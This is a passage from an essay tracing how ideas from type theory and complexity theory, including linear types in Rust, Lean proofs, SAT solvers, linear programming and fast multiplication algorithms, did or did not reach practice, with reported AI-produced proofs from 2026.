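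The idea that eventually helped came from Girard's linear logic (1987), in which each assumption must be used exactly once. Ordinary logic allows any number of uses, so if a euro buys a coffee and a euro buys a tea, someone with one euro can apparently have both. In linear logic, the euro is gone after the coffee. Wadler and others soon applied this to programs. If a type system ensures that only one part of a program can use a value, the compiler can determine when it is safe to free that value's memory.

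In 1994 Mads Tofte and Jean-Pierre Talpin added a second idea, which was to divide memory into regions, each of which the program frees all at once, and to record in each pointer's type which region it points into. *Region-Based Memory Management in Cyclone* (Grossman, Morrisett and colleagues, 2002) brought regions to Cyclone, a safe dialect of C that later gained pointers with a single owner. *The Fascinating Influence of Cyclone* traces those pointers back through Wadler to Girard. Most of the users listed in *Simplifying Regions* (Morrisett, 2005) were university projects on networks and operating systems, and the language never spread much further.

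Rust 1.0 came out in 2015. Every value in Rust has one owner, and the compiler frees the memory when the owner goes away. Assigning a list to a second variable moves it, and the compiler rejects any later use of the first. Other parts of the program can borrow a value, but only under a further rule: there can be many readers or one writer, never both. The compiler therefore rejects this program:

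```
let mut scores = vec![90, 85];
let first = &scores[0];
scores.push(70);
println!("{}", first);
```

The second line borrows the first score for reading. The third adds a score, but the list has room for only two, so Rust would have to copy the list to a larger block of memory and free the old one. `first` would then point to freed memory when the last line uses it. The equivalent C++ program compiles, and may print the right answer, print nonsense or crash. Rust accepts the program if the last two lines are swapped, because nothing then uses `first` after the list changes.

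Some code, such as code that controls hardware, can't follow these rules, so Rust lets programmers mark a block as "unsafe" and take responsibility for it. In 2018 Ralf Jung, Derek Dreyer and two colleagues published RustBelt, a machine-checked proof that a core version of Rust prevents memory errors and conflicting access by parallel threads. It uses separation logic, the method behind Facebook's Infer. The proof also sets out the conditions each library with unsafe blocks must meet, and the group proved that several standard libraries meet them. While working on it, Jung found an error in Rust's library for locks that could have let two threads change the same data at once.

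RustBelt came three years after Rust 1.0, so its label is "explained afterwards". Like the proofs about Java, it covers a smaller language than the one people use. Rust's developers have known since 2015 of a flaw in the full compiler, which assumes an implied constraint holds without checking it. In 2024 programmers published a joke library that used the flaw to cause memory errors without any unsafe blocks.

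### What happened in Android

Google announced support for Rust in Android's own code in 2021. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the number of memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that in 2025 they made up less than 20 percent of all Android vulnerabilities for the first time. Only part of this decline is due to Rust, since Google's programmers also write new code in Java and Kotlin.

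The comparison by lines of code is more direct. Android contained about 5 million lines of Rust. Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in them, in an unsafe part of an image decoder, and fixed it before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million for Android's C and C++. The comparison is somewhat unfair because attackers and researchers have had much longer to search the older code. But if the Rust code still hid a hundred times as many vulnerabilities, its rate would be about 20 per million, a fiftieth of the rate for C and C++.

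Vander Stoep also found that Google's engineers rolled back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones, and spent 25 percent less time reviewing Rust code. By 2025 they were adding slightly more Rust than C++ to the parts of Android that Google writes. Older code is harder to replace. When security researchers showed they could take over Pixel phones through the modem, Google added a Rust component to the existing modem software instead of rewriting it, according to Ars Technica's *Google shoehorned Rust into Pixel 10 modem to make legacy code safer* (2026).

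### Papers or experience?

The Rust Project's *Influences* describes Rust as "not a particularly original language". It credits C++ for moving values between owners, Cyclone and the ML Kit (a compiler built on Tofte and Talpin's work) for regions, and ML's descendants for type inference. C++ programmers had long followed the convention that one part of a program owns each piece of memory, but C++ doesn't enforce it. *On Memory Management and Rust* (2017) points out that a C++ compiler accepts a program that keeps using a variable after moving its contents elsewhere.

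The enforcement came largely from the papers. Niko Matsakis, who designed much of the borrowing system, wrote in an early proposal, *Rust with Pointer Lifetimes*, that borrowing generalised a construct from Wadler's work on linear types. The Rust Project's compiler documentation, *The Borrow Checker* (2012), presents the rules in the notation of a type theory paper. It took several attempts to turn them into something programmers would tolerate. Walton (2013) admitted in *The New Borrow Check in a Nutshell* that the existing rules were hard to understand and excluded too many valid programs, and described a simpler replacement.

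Graydon Hoare (not the Tony Hoare of Hoare logic), who started Rust in 2006, gives the most useful account. In InfoQ's *Interview on Rust, a Systems Programming Language Developed by Mozilla* (2012), he said he wanted to revive good ideas from languages of the late 1970s and early 1980s for "frustrated C++ developers". In a 2023 post on his blog, graydon2, he recalled that early Rust already had a more limited form of the rule allowing many readers or one writer. He objected to lifetimes, the annotations that tell the compiler how long a borrowed value stays valid, and still thinks they are not worth the trouble. He says he "completely lost" the broader argument about complex types to the type-system people.

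Yet Hoare also thinks that the simpler, slower language he wanted would probably have had no future. He had no reason to flatter the side that beat him, so this is fairly good evidence that the theory helped. Linear types still count as "guided", because C++ programmers had the problem and half of the solution. Rust also dropped typestate, an idea from the literature that tracks, for example, whether a file is open or closed. Hoare says the other types made it redundant, so within Rust it counts as "unused".

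### Dependent types and Lean

In System F a program can take a type as input, but a type can't depend on a value, such as a number. Dependent types allow this, as in "list of n numbers". The type of a function that joins lists of lengths m and n can then require a result of length m + n, so the compiler will reject a version that loses an item. Through Howard's correspondence, dependent types can express almost any mathematical statement. For example, "every number has a larger prime" is the type of a program that takes a number n and returns a number p, with proofs that p is prime and larger than n.

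N. G. de Bruijn used dependent types in 1968 in Automath, a language for proofs that a computer could check. The logician Per Martin-Löf made them the basis of a full theory of mathematics. Girard showed that the first version, from 1971, was contradictory because it had a type of all types, and Martin-Löf replaced it. In 1985 Thierry Coquand and Gérard Huet combined dependent types with System F in the calculus of constructions. This became the basis of Coq (now Rocq), the proof assistant used to check Gonthier's proof of the four-colour theorem and to verify the CompCert compiler.

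Leonardo de Moura started Lean, which has a similar foundation, at Microsoft in 2013. Mathematicians adopted it partly because of Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics that volunteers began in 2017. In 2020 Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, asked for help checking a proof of his own that he was not quite sure of. Volunteers finished checking it in Lean in 2022.

AI systems now write far more mathematics than people can read. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with Claude. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about a function that governs how prime numbers are distributed. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, with no accompanying paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

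A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct. Experts in number theory had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, so nobody had to trust Alpöge's wording. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers come with formal proofs that, assuming ordinary set theory, they can't accept a false proof.

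On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis. It had not been formally checked, and within hours readers using AI models had reported problems in it. Lean's certificate leaves no such doubt, but it doesn't show why the hypothesis is true. Torres reports that Scott Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to extract the ideas.

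Dependent types may not have been essential for this. Gerwin Klein's group used the proof assistant Isabelle for seL4, and Isabelle's logic descends from Church's 1940 system. Isabelle can also express the Riemann hypothesis. AI companies seem to have chosen Lean as much for Mathlib as for its type theory. The label is still "originated" because checking a proof by checking a program's type began with the theory.

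| | Result | First system | Wide use | Research lag | Adoption lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymorphic types (Java generics) | 1972 | 1985 | 2004 | 13 years | 19 years |
| Linear types (Rust) | 1987 | 2015 | 2025 | 28 years | 10 years |
| Dependent types (Coq and Lean) | 1968 | 2005 | 2026 | 37 years | 21 years |

The first systems are Miranda, Rust 1.0 and Coq as Gonthier used it. Wide use dates from Java 5, from the year Rust overtook C++ in Google's new Android code, and from when Lean became the usual check on AI-written mathematics. The research lags would be shorter if measured from later versions of the same ideas. Miranda's would be seven years from Milner's 1978 paper, Rust's 25 years from Wadler's 1990 work on linear types, and Coq's 20 years from the calculus of constructions.

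### Languages that did without

Many of the most successful languages used almost none of this theory. C's types mainly tell the compiler how much memory a value needs, and programmers can override them at will. Python and JavaScript check types only while a program runs. Brendan Eich wrote the first version of JavaScript in ten days in 1995, and it became the language of the web because every browser included it.

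Types eventually reached JavaScript, but in a form that theorists would once have called broken. Microsoft released TypeScript, which adds types to JavaScript, in 2012, and listed a sound type system among its non-goals. TypeScript lets a program treat a list of dogs as a list of animals and then add a cat to it. Java's type checker has the same gap for arrays, but Java raises an error at run time when the program tries to add the cat. TypeScript removes all types before the program runs, so the mistake goes undetected. In August 2025 TypeScript became the most used language on GitHub, the main site for sharing code.

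TypeScript's type system is unsound, but it can still find errors. In 2017 Zheng Gao, Christian Bird and Earl Barr estimated that it would have caught 15 percent of a sample of 400 bugs that JavaScript programmers had already fixed. The evidence that typed languages produce better software overall is weak. In 2014 Baishakhi Ray and colleagues found slightly fewer bug fixes in GitHub projects written in more strongly typed languages, but a 2019 reanalysis by Emery Berger and colleagues found that most of the differences between languages disappeared and the rest were tiny.

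That is hard to reconcile with Android's figures unless the benefit of types depends on the kind of error. Most bugs in a web page are ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong formula, and types catch only some of them. Rust's rules eliminate nearly all of one kind of error that is especially useful to attackers. Tate makes the same distinction in calling soundness "a security guarantee, not a usability concern". A programmer is unlikely to write Amin and Tate's program by accident, but an attacker would write it deliberately.

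## Complexity theory: hard problems that get solved and fast algorithms that go unused

Complexity theory classifies problems by how much time and memory they need, but its classifications are often only a rough guide to what is practical. Engineers solve large cases of supposedly hard problems every day. In 1990, for example, theorists proved that Milner's method for inferring types in the programming language ML takes exponential time on some programs. ML programmers had used it for over a decade and had hardly noticed, because people don't write programs like that. Theorists have also published fast algorithms that save time only on inputs too large for any computer to ever handle.

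### NP-completeness as a warning

Fitting a college's exams into three time slots may take a lot of trial and error, but checking a finished timetable is quick. Problems whose solutions are quick to check form a class called NP. In 1971 Stephen Cook, at the University of Toronto, proved that a fast algorithm for one of them, satisfiability, would give a fast algorithm for all the others. Leonid Levin independently found much the same result in the Soviet Union and published it in 1973.

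A satisfiability problem has variables that can be true or false and a list of conditions called clauses. Each clause joins some variables or their opposites with "or", as in "a or not b". The question is whether some choice of values makes every clause true. The timetable reduces to satisfiability as follows.

1. For each exam, create three variables, such as "physics is in slot 1", "physics is in slot 2" and "physics is in slot 3".
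2. For each exam, add a clause requiring at least one of its three variables to be true.
3. For each pair of exams with a student in common, add three clauses, such as "physics is not in slot 1, or chemistry is not in slot 1".

Four exams with five clashing pairs give 12 variables and 4 + 15 = 19 clauses. Any values that satisfy all 19 clauses give a timetable, and any timetable gives such values, so a program that solves satisfiability can also make timetables. Cook's reduction turns any problem in NP into satisfiability, using clauses that describe each step of the program that checks a solution.

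In 1972 Richard Karp, at Berkeley, used reductions starting from satisfiability to show that 21 well-known problems in packing, routing, scheduling and other areas are also NP-complete, meaning that they are in NP and at least as hard as everything else in NP. In 1979 Michael Garey and David Johnson listed more than 300 NP-complete problems in a handbook. It includes a cartoon of an employee telling the boss that he can't find an efficient algorithm, but neither can a long line of famous people.

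The theory was mainly useful in practice for telling engineers when to stop looking for an exact algorithm that is always fast. Once they recognised a problem as NP-complete, they had good reason to settle for approximate answers or special cases. No product depends on the theorem, so we cannot date a first system that used it, but the label "guided" fits.

The warning still depends on an unproved belief, usually written P ≠ NP, that no NP-complete problem has a polynomial-time algorithm. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that on 23 November 2026 Anthropic, and later the same day OpenAI, released proofs of a related conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, which theorists had considered a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. It concerns the permanent, a sum of products of matrix entries that looks almost the same as the determinant. Circuits that only add and multiply can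 compute the determinant in a polynomial number of steps, but not the permanent.

### Solvers that learn from conflicts

Engineers' inputs are often much easier than the worst case. The basic method for satisfiability dates from 1962, when Martin Davis, George Logemann and Donald Loveland published it as a way to prove theorems in logic. It tries a value for a variable, works out what follows, and goes back to try the other value if a clause becomes false. In 1996 João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah, who worked on chip design at the University of Michigan, improved the method with clause learning in a solver called GRASP.

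Suppose a solver is choosing which software packages to install. A drawing program needs two libraries, P and Q. A text editor works with either library but fails if both are present.

1. The solver guesses that it should install the editor. Nothing follows yet, because it can still leave out P or Q.
2. It makes guesses about twenty unrelated packages.
3. It guesses that it should install the drawing program. This forces it to install P and Q, which breaks the editor's clause.
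4. It traces the failure back through the forced steps and finds that only the editor and the drawing program caused it. It adds a new clause, "not the editor, or not the drawing program".
5. It jumps back to the point just after step 1, where the new clause immediately rules out the drawing program.

A solver without step 4 would rule out the drawing program only for the current choice of the twenty other packages. It could run into the same conflict again after each change to them, up to 2²⁰ (about a million) times.

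In 2001 a group at Princeton released Chaff, which was 10 to 100 times as fast as GRASP and other solvers on difficult problems. Much of the gain came from careful engineering. For example, a clause can't force anything while two of its entries could still be true, so Chaff watches only two entries in each clause. Later solvers can handle industrial formulas with millions of variables, and chip makers, verification tools and package managers depend on them. Theorists had translated problems into satisfiability to study how hard the problems are, and engineers now use the same translations to solve them.

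Worst-case theory could not have predicted this, because a few hard formulas are enough to make a problem NP-complete. Studying random formulas did not help much either. With about 4.3 three-entry clauses per variable, random formulas become very hard for these solvers at a few hundred variables. Industrial formulas have a structure that random ones lack, but theorists have struggled to define it exactly. In 2003 Ryan Williams, Carla Gomes and Bart Selman described a logistics problem with 6,783 variables in which setting 12 well-chosen ones makes the rest easy. That helps explain why solvers succeed, but nobody can reliably predict how long a solver will need on a new formula.

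Theory has explained these solvers' failures better than their successes. In 1985 Armin Haken studied formulas stating that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes with no sharing. He proved that any refutation using the kind of reasoning in step 4 must be exponentially long. Ordinary clause learning therefore gets stuck on a few dozen pigeons, even though it is obvious to a person that they don't fit. We label the theory of these solvers "explained afterwards", although the explanation is incomplete, as it is for deep networks.

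### Beating exhaustive search in theory

Around the year 2000, theorists began to rely on a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It states that solving satisfiability with three entries per clause takes at least cⁿ steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables and c is a constant greater than 1. Many proofs that other problems have no fast algorithm relied on this hypothesis.

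OpenAI announced on 26 October 2026, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, that the hypothesis is false. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) appeared the next day, with a proof that a Claude model had found on 16 October without human input. The algorithm's running time is 2 to a power that grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n, so it is eventually faster than cⁿ for every c above 1.

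Stefan Szeider of TU Wien calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the faster of OpenAI's two algorithms just tries every combination unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with 39,457 digits. Richard Lipton (one of the three critics of program proofs in 1979) and Kenneth Regan call such methods galactic algorithms, because they are fastest only on inputs too large ever to occur. The method that solves formulas with a million variables is clause learning, even though it still takes exponential time on pigeonhole formulas.

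### Linear programming, where practice came first

In 2006 David Applegate and colleagues found a tour through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that it was the shortest possible. Finding a shortest tour is at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. Their program used linear programming for much of the computation. Linear programming is a way to find the best plan when the goal and all the limits are simple sums.

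For example, a workshop earns €3 on each chair and €2 on each stool. It can make at most four items a day, and at most three of them can be chairs. On a graph with chairs on one axis and stools on the other, the possible plans fill a four-sided shape, and the best plan is always at a corner.

| Corner | Chairs | Stools | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | €0 |
| B | 3 | 0 | €9 |
| C | 3 | 1 | €11 |
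| D | 0 | 4 | €8 |

George Dantzig invented the simplex method for the US Air Force in 1947. It moves from corner to corner along the edges, always towards higher earnings. Here it goes from A to B to C and stops, because both of C's neighbours earn less. A problem with thousands of variables has too many corners to list, but the method usually needs only a few steps for each limit. According to Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Discover the Optimal Way to Optimize* (2025), the simplex method is still among the most widely used tools for logistics and supply-chain decisions.

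In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed a case where the simplex method is slow. They squashed a d-dimensional cube so that the method, under Dantzig's rule for choosing the next edge, visits all 2ᵈ corners. With 50 dimensions and a million corners a second, this would take 36 years. Companies kept using the method because it did not take nearly that many steps on their own problems.

Leonid Khachiyan, a Soviet mathematician, published the first polynomial-time method for linear programming in 1979. His ellipsoid method draws an egg-shaped region around all the possible solutions and tests its centre. If the centre breaks one of the limits, the method discards the half on the wrong side and draws a slightly smaller region around the rest. With 1,000 variables, about 2,000 steps are guaranteed to shrink the volume only by a factor of 2.7. The discovery made the front page of the *New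 York Times*, but the simplex method was far faster in practice, so the ellipsoid method counts as "unused" for solving linear programs.

In 1984, Narendra Karmarkar of Bell Labs found a polynomial-time method for linear programming that was also fast in practice. It moves through the interior of the shape formed by the possible solutions and avoids the corners until the end. AT&T, which owned Bell Labs, began selling a system based on it in 1988 for up to $8.9 million. By about 1995, the leading commercial packages offered interior-point methods alongside the simplex method. The research lag is therefore four years, from 1984 to 1988, and the adoption lag is about seven, from 1988 to 1995. The label is "guided" because companies had already been solving linear programs for decades.

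Practitioners could have developed practical interior-point methods without Karmarkar. In 1986 Philip Gill and colleagues showed that his method was closely related to barrier methods from the 1950s and 1960s, which had gone out of fashion. But nobody had seriously tried those methods on large linear programs. Karmarkar's theorem, along with some bold claims about speed, gave people a reason to try, and the competition led to better simplex programs too. This is decent evidence that a worst-case theorem can be useful even when its main ingredients already exist.

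Theorists did not explain why the simplex method works well in practice until 2001. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng proved that if a little random noise is added to the numbers in any problem, even the worst one, a version of the method takes a polynomial number of steps on average. Slow cases like Klee and Minty's therefore depend on exact numbers, and the measured quantities in real problems are noisy. This approach, called smoothed analysis, is a clear case of "explained afterwards". The first bound grew with the 86th power of the number of limits, which made it far too large to predict real running times, but later proofs have made it much smaller.

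### Two answers in November 2026

Khachiyan's and Karmarkar's methods both take more arithmetic steps when the numbers in the problem have more digits. The ninth problem on Stephen Smale's 1998 list for the next century was whether there is a strongly polynomial method, meaning one without this dependence. The problem was still open in February, when *Circuit Diameter of Polyhedra is Strongly Polynomial* (Natura, 2026) described a possible route to such a method. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) reports that OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm on 24 November. The algorithm seems unlikely to change practice soon, because the numbers in real linear programs usually fit in 64 bits, so their length is rarely what makes a problem slow.

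On the same day, OpenAI disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a fairly short path of edges joins any two corners of such a shape. Some shapes have corners with no short path between them, so a method that walks along edges can't always finish in polynomial time, whichever edges it chooses. Sophie Huiberts, who studies the simplex method, thinks the result has limited practical relevance. She writes in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the smallest shape in the proof has about 10^(10¹⁹) dimensions, a figure she got from an AI model.

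Her more important reason is that real simplex programs don't follow the exact edges. Among other tricks, they shift the limits slightly before they start. Engineers adopted this trick because it worked. Huiberts and her colleagues had already shown that the simplex method runs in polynomial time with such shifts, and theorists have now proved that it doesn't without them.

### Matrix multiplication

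Training and running neural networks consist mostly of multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The school method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes n³ multiplications and almost as many additions, or about 2n³ operations. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, but it takes 18 additions and subtractions instead of four.

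The entries can themselves be matrices, so a program can cut large matrices into quarters and use the same trick. For n = 16, the school method takes 7,936 operations. One round of Strassen's method takes seven 8-by-8 products of 960 operations each, plus 18 additions of 64 operations each, for a total of 7,872. Repeating the trick inside each smaller product saves another eighth of the multiplications at every level, and the total number of operations grows like n^2.81.

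In practice, Strassen's method saves time only on much larger matrices. *Strassen Multisystolic Array Hardware Architectures* (2025) reviews versions for ordinary processors and graphics chips and finds that the minimum size for saving time ranges from 896 to 16,384 rows. On smaller matrices, moving the extra intermediate matrices in and out of memory takes longer than the arithmetic the method saves. The method also loses some accuracy to rounding.

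IBM and Cray offered Strassen's method in their mathematical libraries by 1990, a research lag of 21 years. It also works on graphics chips, according to *Part of the Strassen algorithm can speed up matrix multiplication* (2026). But most programs still call routines that use the method taught in school, and chip makers build special circuits for that method. Strassen's method therefore counts as "guided", and it still has no wide-use date more than 35 years after IBM and Cray offered it.

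Theorists lowered the exponent of matrix multiplication, the power of n in the running time, from 2.376 in 1990 to about 2.371 in 2026, and many researchers expected the true value to be 2. In October 2026 OpenAI proved that an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, is possible. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains the matching result of 24 November, that no method can do better.

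OpenAI's first proof of matrix multiplication in exponent 9/4 showed that an algorithm exists without constructing it. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) and *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) then gave explicit algorithms. Pass calls the result "galactic" because the constant factors are enormous.

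A rough calculation shows how much constants matter. If the new method takes C·n^2.25 operations, that is fewer than 2n³ once n exceeds (C/2)^(4/3). The values of C below are assumptions, and the storage figures are for one matrix at eight bytes per entry.

| Assumed C | Break-even n | Storage for one matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 4,000 | 126 megabytes |
| 1 million | 40 million | 12.6 petabytes |
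| 1 billion | 400 billion | 1.3 million exabytes |

Every thousandfold increase in C raises the break-even size ten-thousandfold. If C were a thousand, the method would be useful today. If C were a million, a single matrix of break-even size would not fit in the memory of the largest scientific supercomputers, and if C were a billion, it would need far more storage than exists in the world.

The lower bound also matters less to engineers than it might seem. Maier reports that multiplying two n-by-n matrices always takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions. For n = 10,000 that is 500 million, while the school method uses a trillion. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a method that uses up to 2,000 times fewer at that size, but it doesn't show how to find one.

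Small improvements to Strassen's own trick look more promising. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) describes how to multiply 4-by-4 matrices with 48 multiplications and 204 other operations, where two rounds of Strassen's method need 49 multiplications. When the method is repeated down to single numbers, it takes more operations than the school method for 256-by-256 matrices but about 13 percent fewer for 1,024-by-1,024 matrices. Its exponent, 2.79, is much worse than 2.25, but it can save arithmetic on matrices of the sizes people use. The paper does not test whether it also saves time, leaving those experiments to future work.

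### Multiplying whole numbers

The school method for multiplying two n-digit numbers takes about n² steps. In 1960 Andrey Kolmogorov, a leading mathematician, conjectured that nothing much faster was possible. Within about a week Anatoly Karatsuba, a 23-year-old student, proved him wrong.

Karatsuba's method multiplies 47 by 59, the primes from the RSA example, using three multiplications instead of four. The school method needs four one-digit products: 4 × 5, 4 × 9, 7 × 5 and 7 × 9. Karatsuba computes 4 × 5 = 20 and 7 × 9 = 63, then adds the digits of each number and multiplies the sums, 11 × 14 = 154. Subtracting 20 and 63 from 154 leaves 71, the sum of the two missing products. The answer is 2,000 + 710 + 63 = 2,773. Repeatedly splitting longer numbers in half in the same way reduces the number of multiplications for n-digit numbers to about n^1.58.

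In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Strassen reached n log n log log n steps. Both methods are in GMP, the standard free library for arithmetic with large numbers, which switches from one method to the next as the numbers get longer. Both methods count as "guided".

David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven removed the last factor in 2019 to reach n log n, but their proof applies only to numbers with more than 2^(1729¹²) bits. Most experts thought n log n was the limit. OpenAI went slightly below it in October 2026, and *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists this among dozens of theoretical results. Neither result has a practical use, so both count as "unused".

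### Edit distance

Engineers adopted the early improvements to matrix and integer multiplication and ignored the later ones. Paul Medvedev, who works on algorithms for DNA, found the same pattern when he systematically examined the problem of computing edit distance. The edit distance between two strings is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. For example, it is three for "apfleee" and "rapleet". Biologists use it to compare genetic sequences.

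In *Theoretical analysis of edit distance algorithms*, Medvedev (2022) asked whether each kind of theoretical analysis of the problem predicted real running times and whether it led to programs that people use. The early work did well on both counts. Robert Wagner and Michael Fischer's 1974 method fills in a table of n² cells, each calculated from three neighbours, and most later programs build on it. In 1985 Esko Ukkonen showed that a program can skip cells far from the table's diagonal, which cuts the work to about kn steps when the edit distance is k.

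Edlib, one of the fastest current programs for comparing sequences, uses Ukkonen's idea. It compares two sequences of a million letters in 1.1 seconds if they differ by 1 percent and in 30 seconds if they differ by 40 percent, so the time rises with the number of differences much as the theory predicts. A third method from the 1980s became the basis of a version of diff, the Unix program that shows how two files differ.

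Medvedev found that hardly any of the algorithms theorists have designed since then are used in practice, and they failed for different reasons.

- A 1980 method cuts the n² steps by a factor of log² n. On 262,144 letters it was about five times as fast as the basic table, and Medvedev estimates that the gain would stay below ten even for a billion letters. In 1999 Gene Myers found a way to pack many cells into one machine word. His method still takes n² steps, but it is faster in practice.
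- Some methods run faster on repetitive strings, but long DNA sequences are not repetitive enough.
- One approximation method guaranteed an answer within a factor of 1,680. Even a factor of three is too much. Human and mouse genes differ by about 19 percent and random sequences by about 53 percent, so an estimate three times too high would make the mouse look unrelated.
- A more accurate approximation takes n^1.898 steps. This improves on n² by a factor of less than nine for a billion letters, and the added complexity would probably cancel the gain.

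In 2015 Arturs Backurs and Piotr Indyk seemed to explain why exact methods had stopped improving. They proved that if a stronger form of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, no exact algorithm can solve the problem in n^1.99 steps, or in n to any fixed power below 2. Medvedev therefore thought it unlikely that worst-case analysis would lead to better algorithms. The results of October 2026 show that the hypothesis is false, so the proof no longer rules out a faster algorithm, but they don't provide one. Biologists still use the methods of 1974, 1985 and 1999.

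Medvedev blames academic incentives, which make testing a new algorithm on real data an afterthought. He wants theorists and programmers to work in the same teams and revise the mathematical model as results come in. This proposal is plausible and resembles how cryptographers designed TLS 1.3. His sample is small, as he admits, but he did count the failures.

### Why theorists value algorithms that nobody runs

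Lipton and Regan defend galactic algorithms partly by arguing that computers may catch up. This has happened with methods that were only moderately too slow. In 1960 Robert Gallager, a student at MIT, invented error-correcting codes that were too demanding for the hardware of the time. Engineers neglected them until the 1990s, and Wi-Fi and 5G phones now use them. But no hardware will ever handle 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables, so the argument doesn't apply to the most extreme examples.

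They also argue that an impractical algorithm's techniques can still be useful. The PCP theorem's long proofs were impractical in 1992, and some of today's zero-knowledge systems descend from them. In 1981 Martin Grötschel, László Lovász and Alexander Schrijver used the ellipsoid method to show that some problems with exponentially many constraints can still be solved in polynomial time. Medvedev notes that the 1980 edit-distance method contributed ideas to Myers's faster one. These examples don't show what share of unused algorithms lead to something useful.

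Knowing the limits of algorithms has some value in itself. Researchers spent fifty years trying to push the exponent of matrix multiplication towards 2, and they can now stop. Karatsuba's result, by contrast, showed that a widely believed limit on integer multiplication did not exist, and it gave programmers a better algorithm.

Many theorists would give a simpler reason, which is that they want to understand computation whether or not anyone profits. AI has made it harder to equate understanding with proving theorems. OpenAI calls its manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and has asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them. A proof that nobody has understood can settle a question, but it is less likely to give an engineer an idea.

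## How often and how slowly: the counts and the cases compared

Medvedev could estimate how many edit-distance algorithms people use because he also listed the ones they ignore, but he covered only one problem. Other researchers have made broader counts of how long software ideas take to mature, how often patents cite scientific papers, and how often theorists find faster algorithms. None of these counts gives the share of theoretical results that people use. The small count of prize-winning papers below is an attempt to estimate that share.

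### Seventeen years for software ideas

In 1985 Samuel Redwine and William Riddle published one of the first studies of how long software ideas take to reach ordinary programmers. Locklear's *Software Technology Maturation and Software Security* (2019) describes their method. They compared fourteen case histories written by specialists, on subjects including the Unix operating system, compilers, formal verification and an Air Force regulation on buying software. They divided each history into six phases, from basic research to popularization, and recorded when each phase began.

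Pfleeger reports the main result as an average of 17 years (range 11 to 23) from a formulated concept to the point where popularization could begin. Once developers had a working version, it took an average of 7.5 years to become widely available. A figure close to the 17-year average had appeared a year earlier in the title of *The magic number eighteen plus or minus three* (Riddle, 1984).

The evidence for the 17-year figure is thin, though people often quote it as if it were a law. Pfleeger objects that Redwine and Riddle used the word "technology" too loosely, applying it to both an operating system and a government standard. Few of the fourteen histories started from a theorem. Locklear notes that Redwine and Riddle themselves thought they had too few cases to establish a typical time.

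The average also leaves out slow cases. Only six of the fourteen technologies had reached popularization by 1985, so the times for the other eight were still unknown. Formal verification was one of those eight. By the dates used here, proofs of programs came into wide use in 2017, fifty years after Floyd's paper. That is more than twice the longest time in Redwine and Riddle's range.

### What patent citations measure

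In 2017 Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones used a far larger sample, 4.8 million US patents and 32 million scientific papers. They measured each paper's distance from the nearest patent in citation links. The distance is 1 if a patent cites the paper, 2 if no patent cites it but a paper at distance 1 does, and so on.

Kellogg Insight's *The Surprisingly Short Journey from Ivory Tower to Patent Office* (2017) reports that 80 percent of papers with at least one citation were connected to a patent by a chain of citations. Computer science patents were among the most likely to cite research papers, while mathematics papers were the least likely to be cited directly by a patent. Theoretical computer science has something in common with both fields, so patents probably cite it directly less often than they cite computer science as a whole.

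On average, about six years passed between a paper and a patent that cited it directly, and indirect links typically appeared within 20 years. Jones concluded that science produces practical benefits within a couple of decades, rather than after 50 or 100 years.

But a patent citation doesn't show that anyone used the paper. Inventors have to list earlier work so that the patent office can judge what is new, and examiners add their own citations. An inventor may cite a paper only to explain how the invention differs from it. Many patents also never lead to a product.

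Indirect links are weaker still. Suppose the introduction to a paper on a faster sorting method mentions a theorem about the limits of sorting, and a patent cites the paper for its method. The theorem then has a distance of 2 from the patent, although the inventor may not have needed or even known about it.

The six-year delay mostly reflects the age of the papers that inventors cite. Someone patenting a lattice encryption chip is more likely to cite a recent design than Ajtai's 1996 theorem, even if the design depends on the theorem. The delay therefore can't be compared with a research lag, which starts with the original result.

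Patents also leave out much of the practical use of research. Theory can be essential to projects that anyone is free to implement, such as Rust, Lean and the TLS standard, without appearing in any patent. Ahmadpoor and Jones showed that science and invention are closely connected, but their 80 percent figure is not an estimate of how much science people use.

### How often algorithms get faster

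Sherry and Thompson (2021) studied theory more directly in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve*. They took 113 problems from 57 textbooks and looked for every exact algorithm that had lowered a problem's worst-case asymptotic running time.

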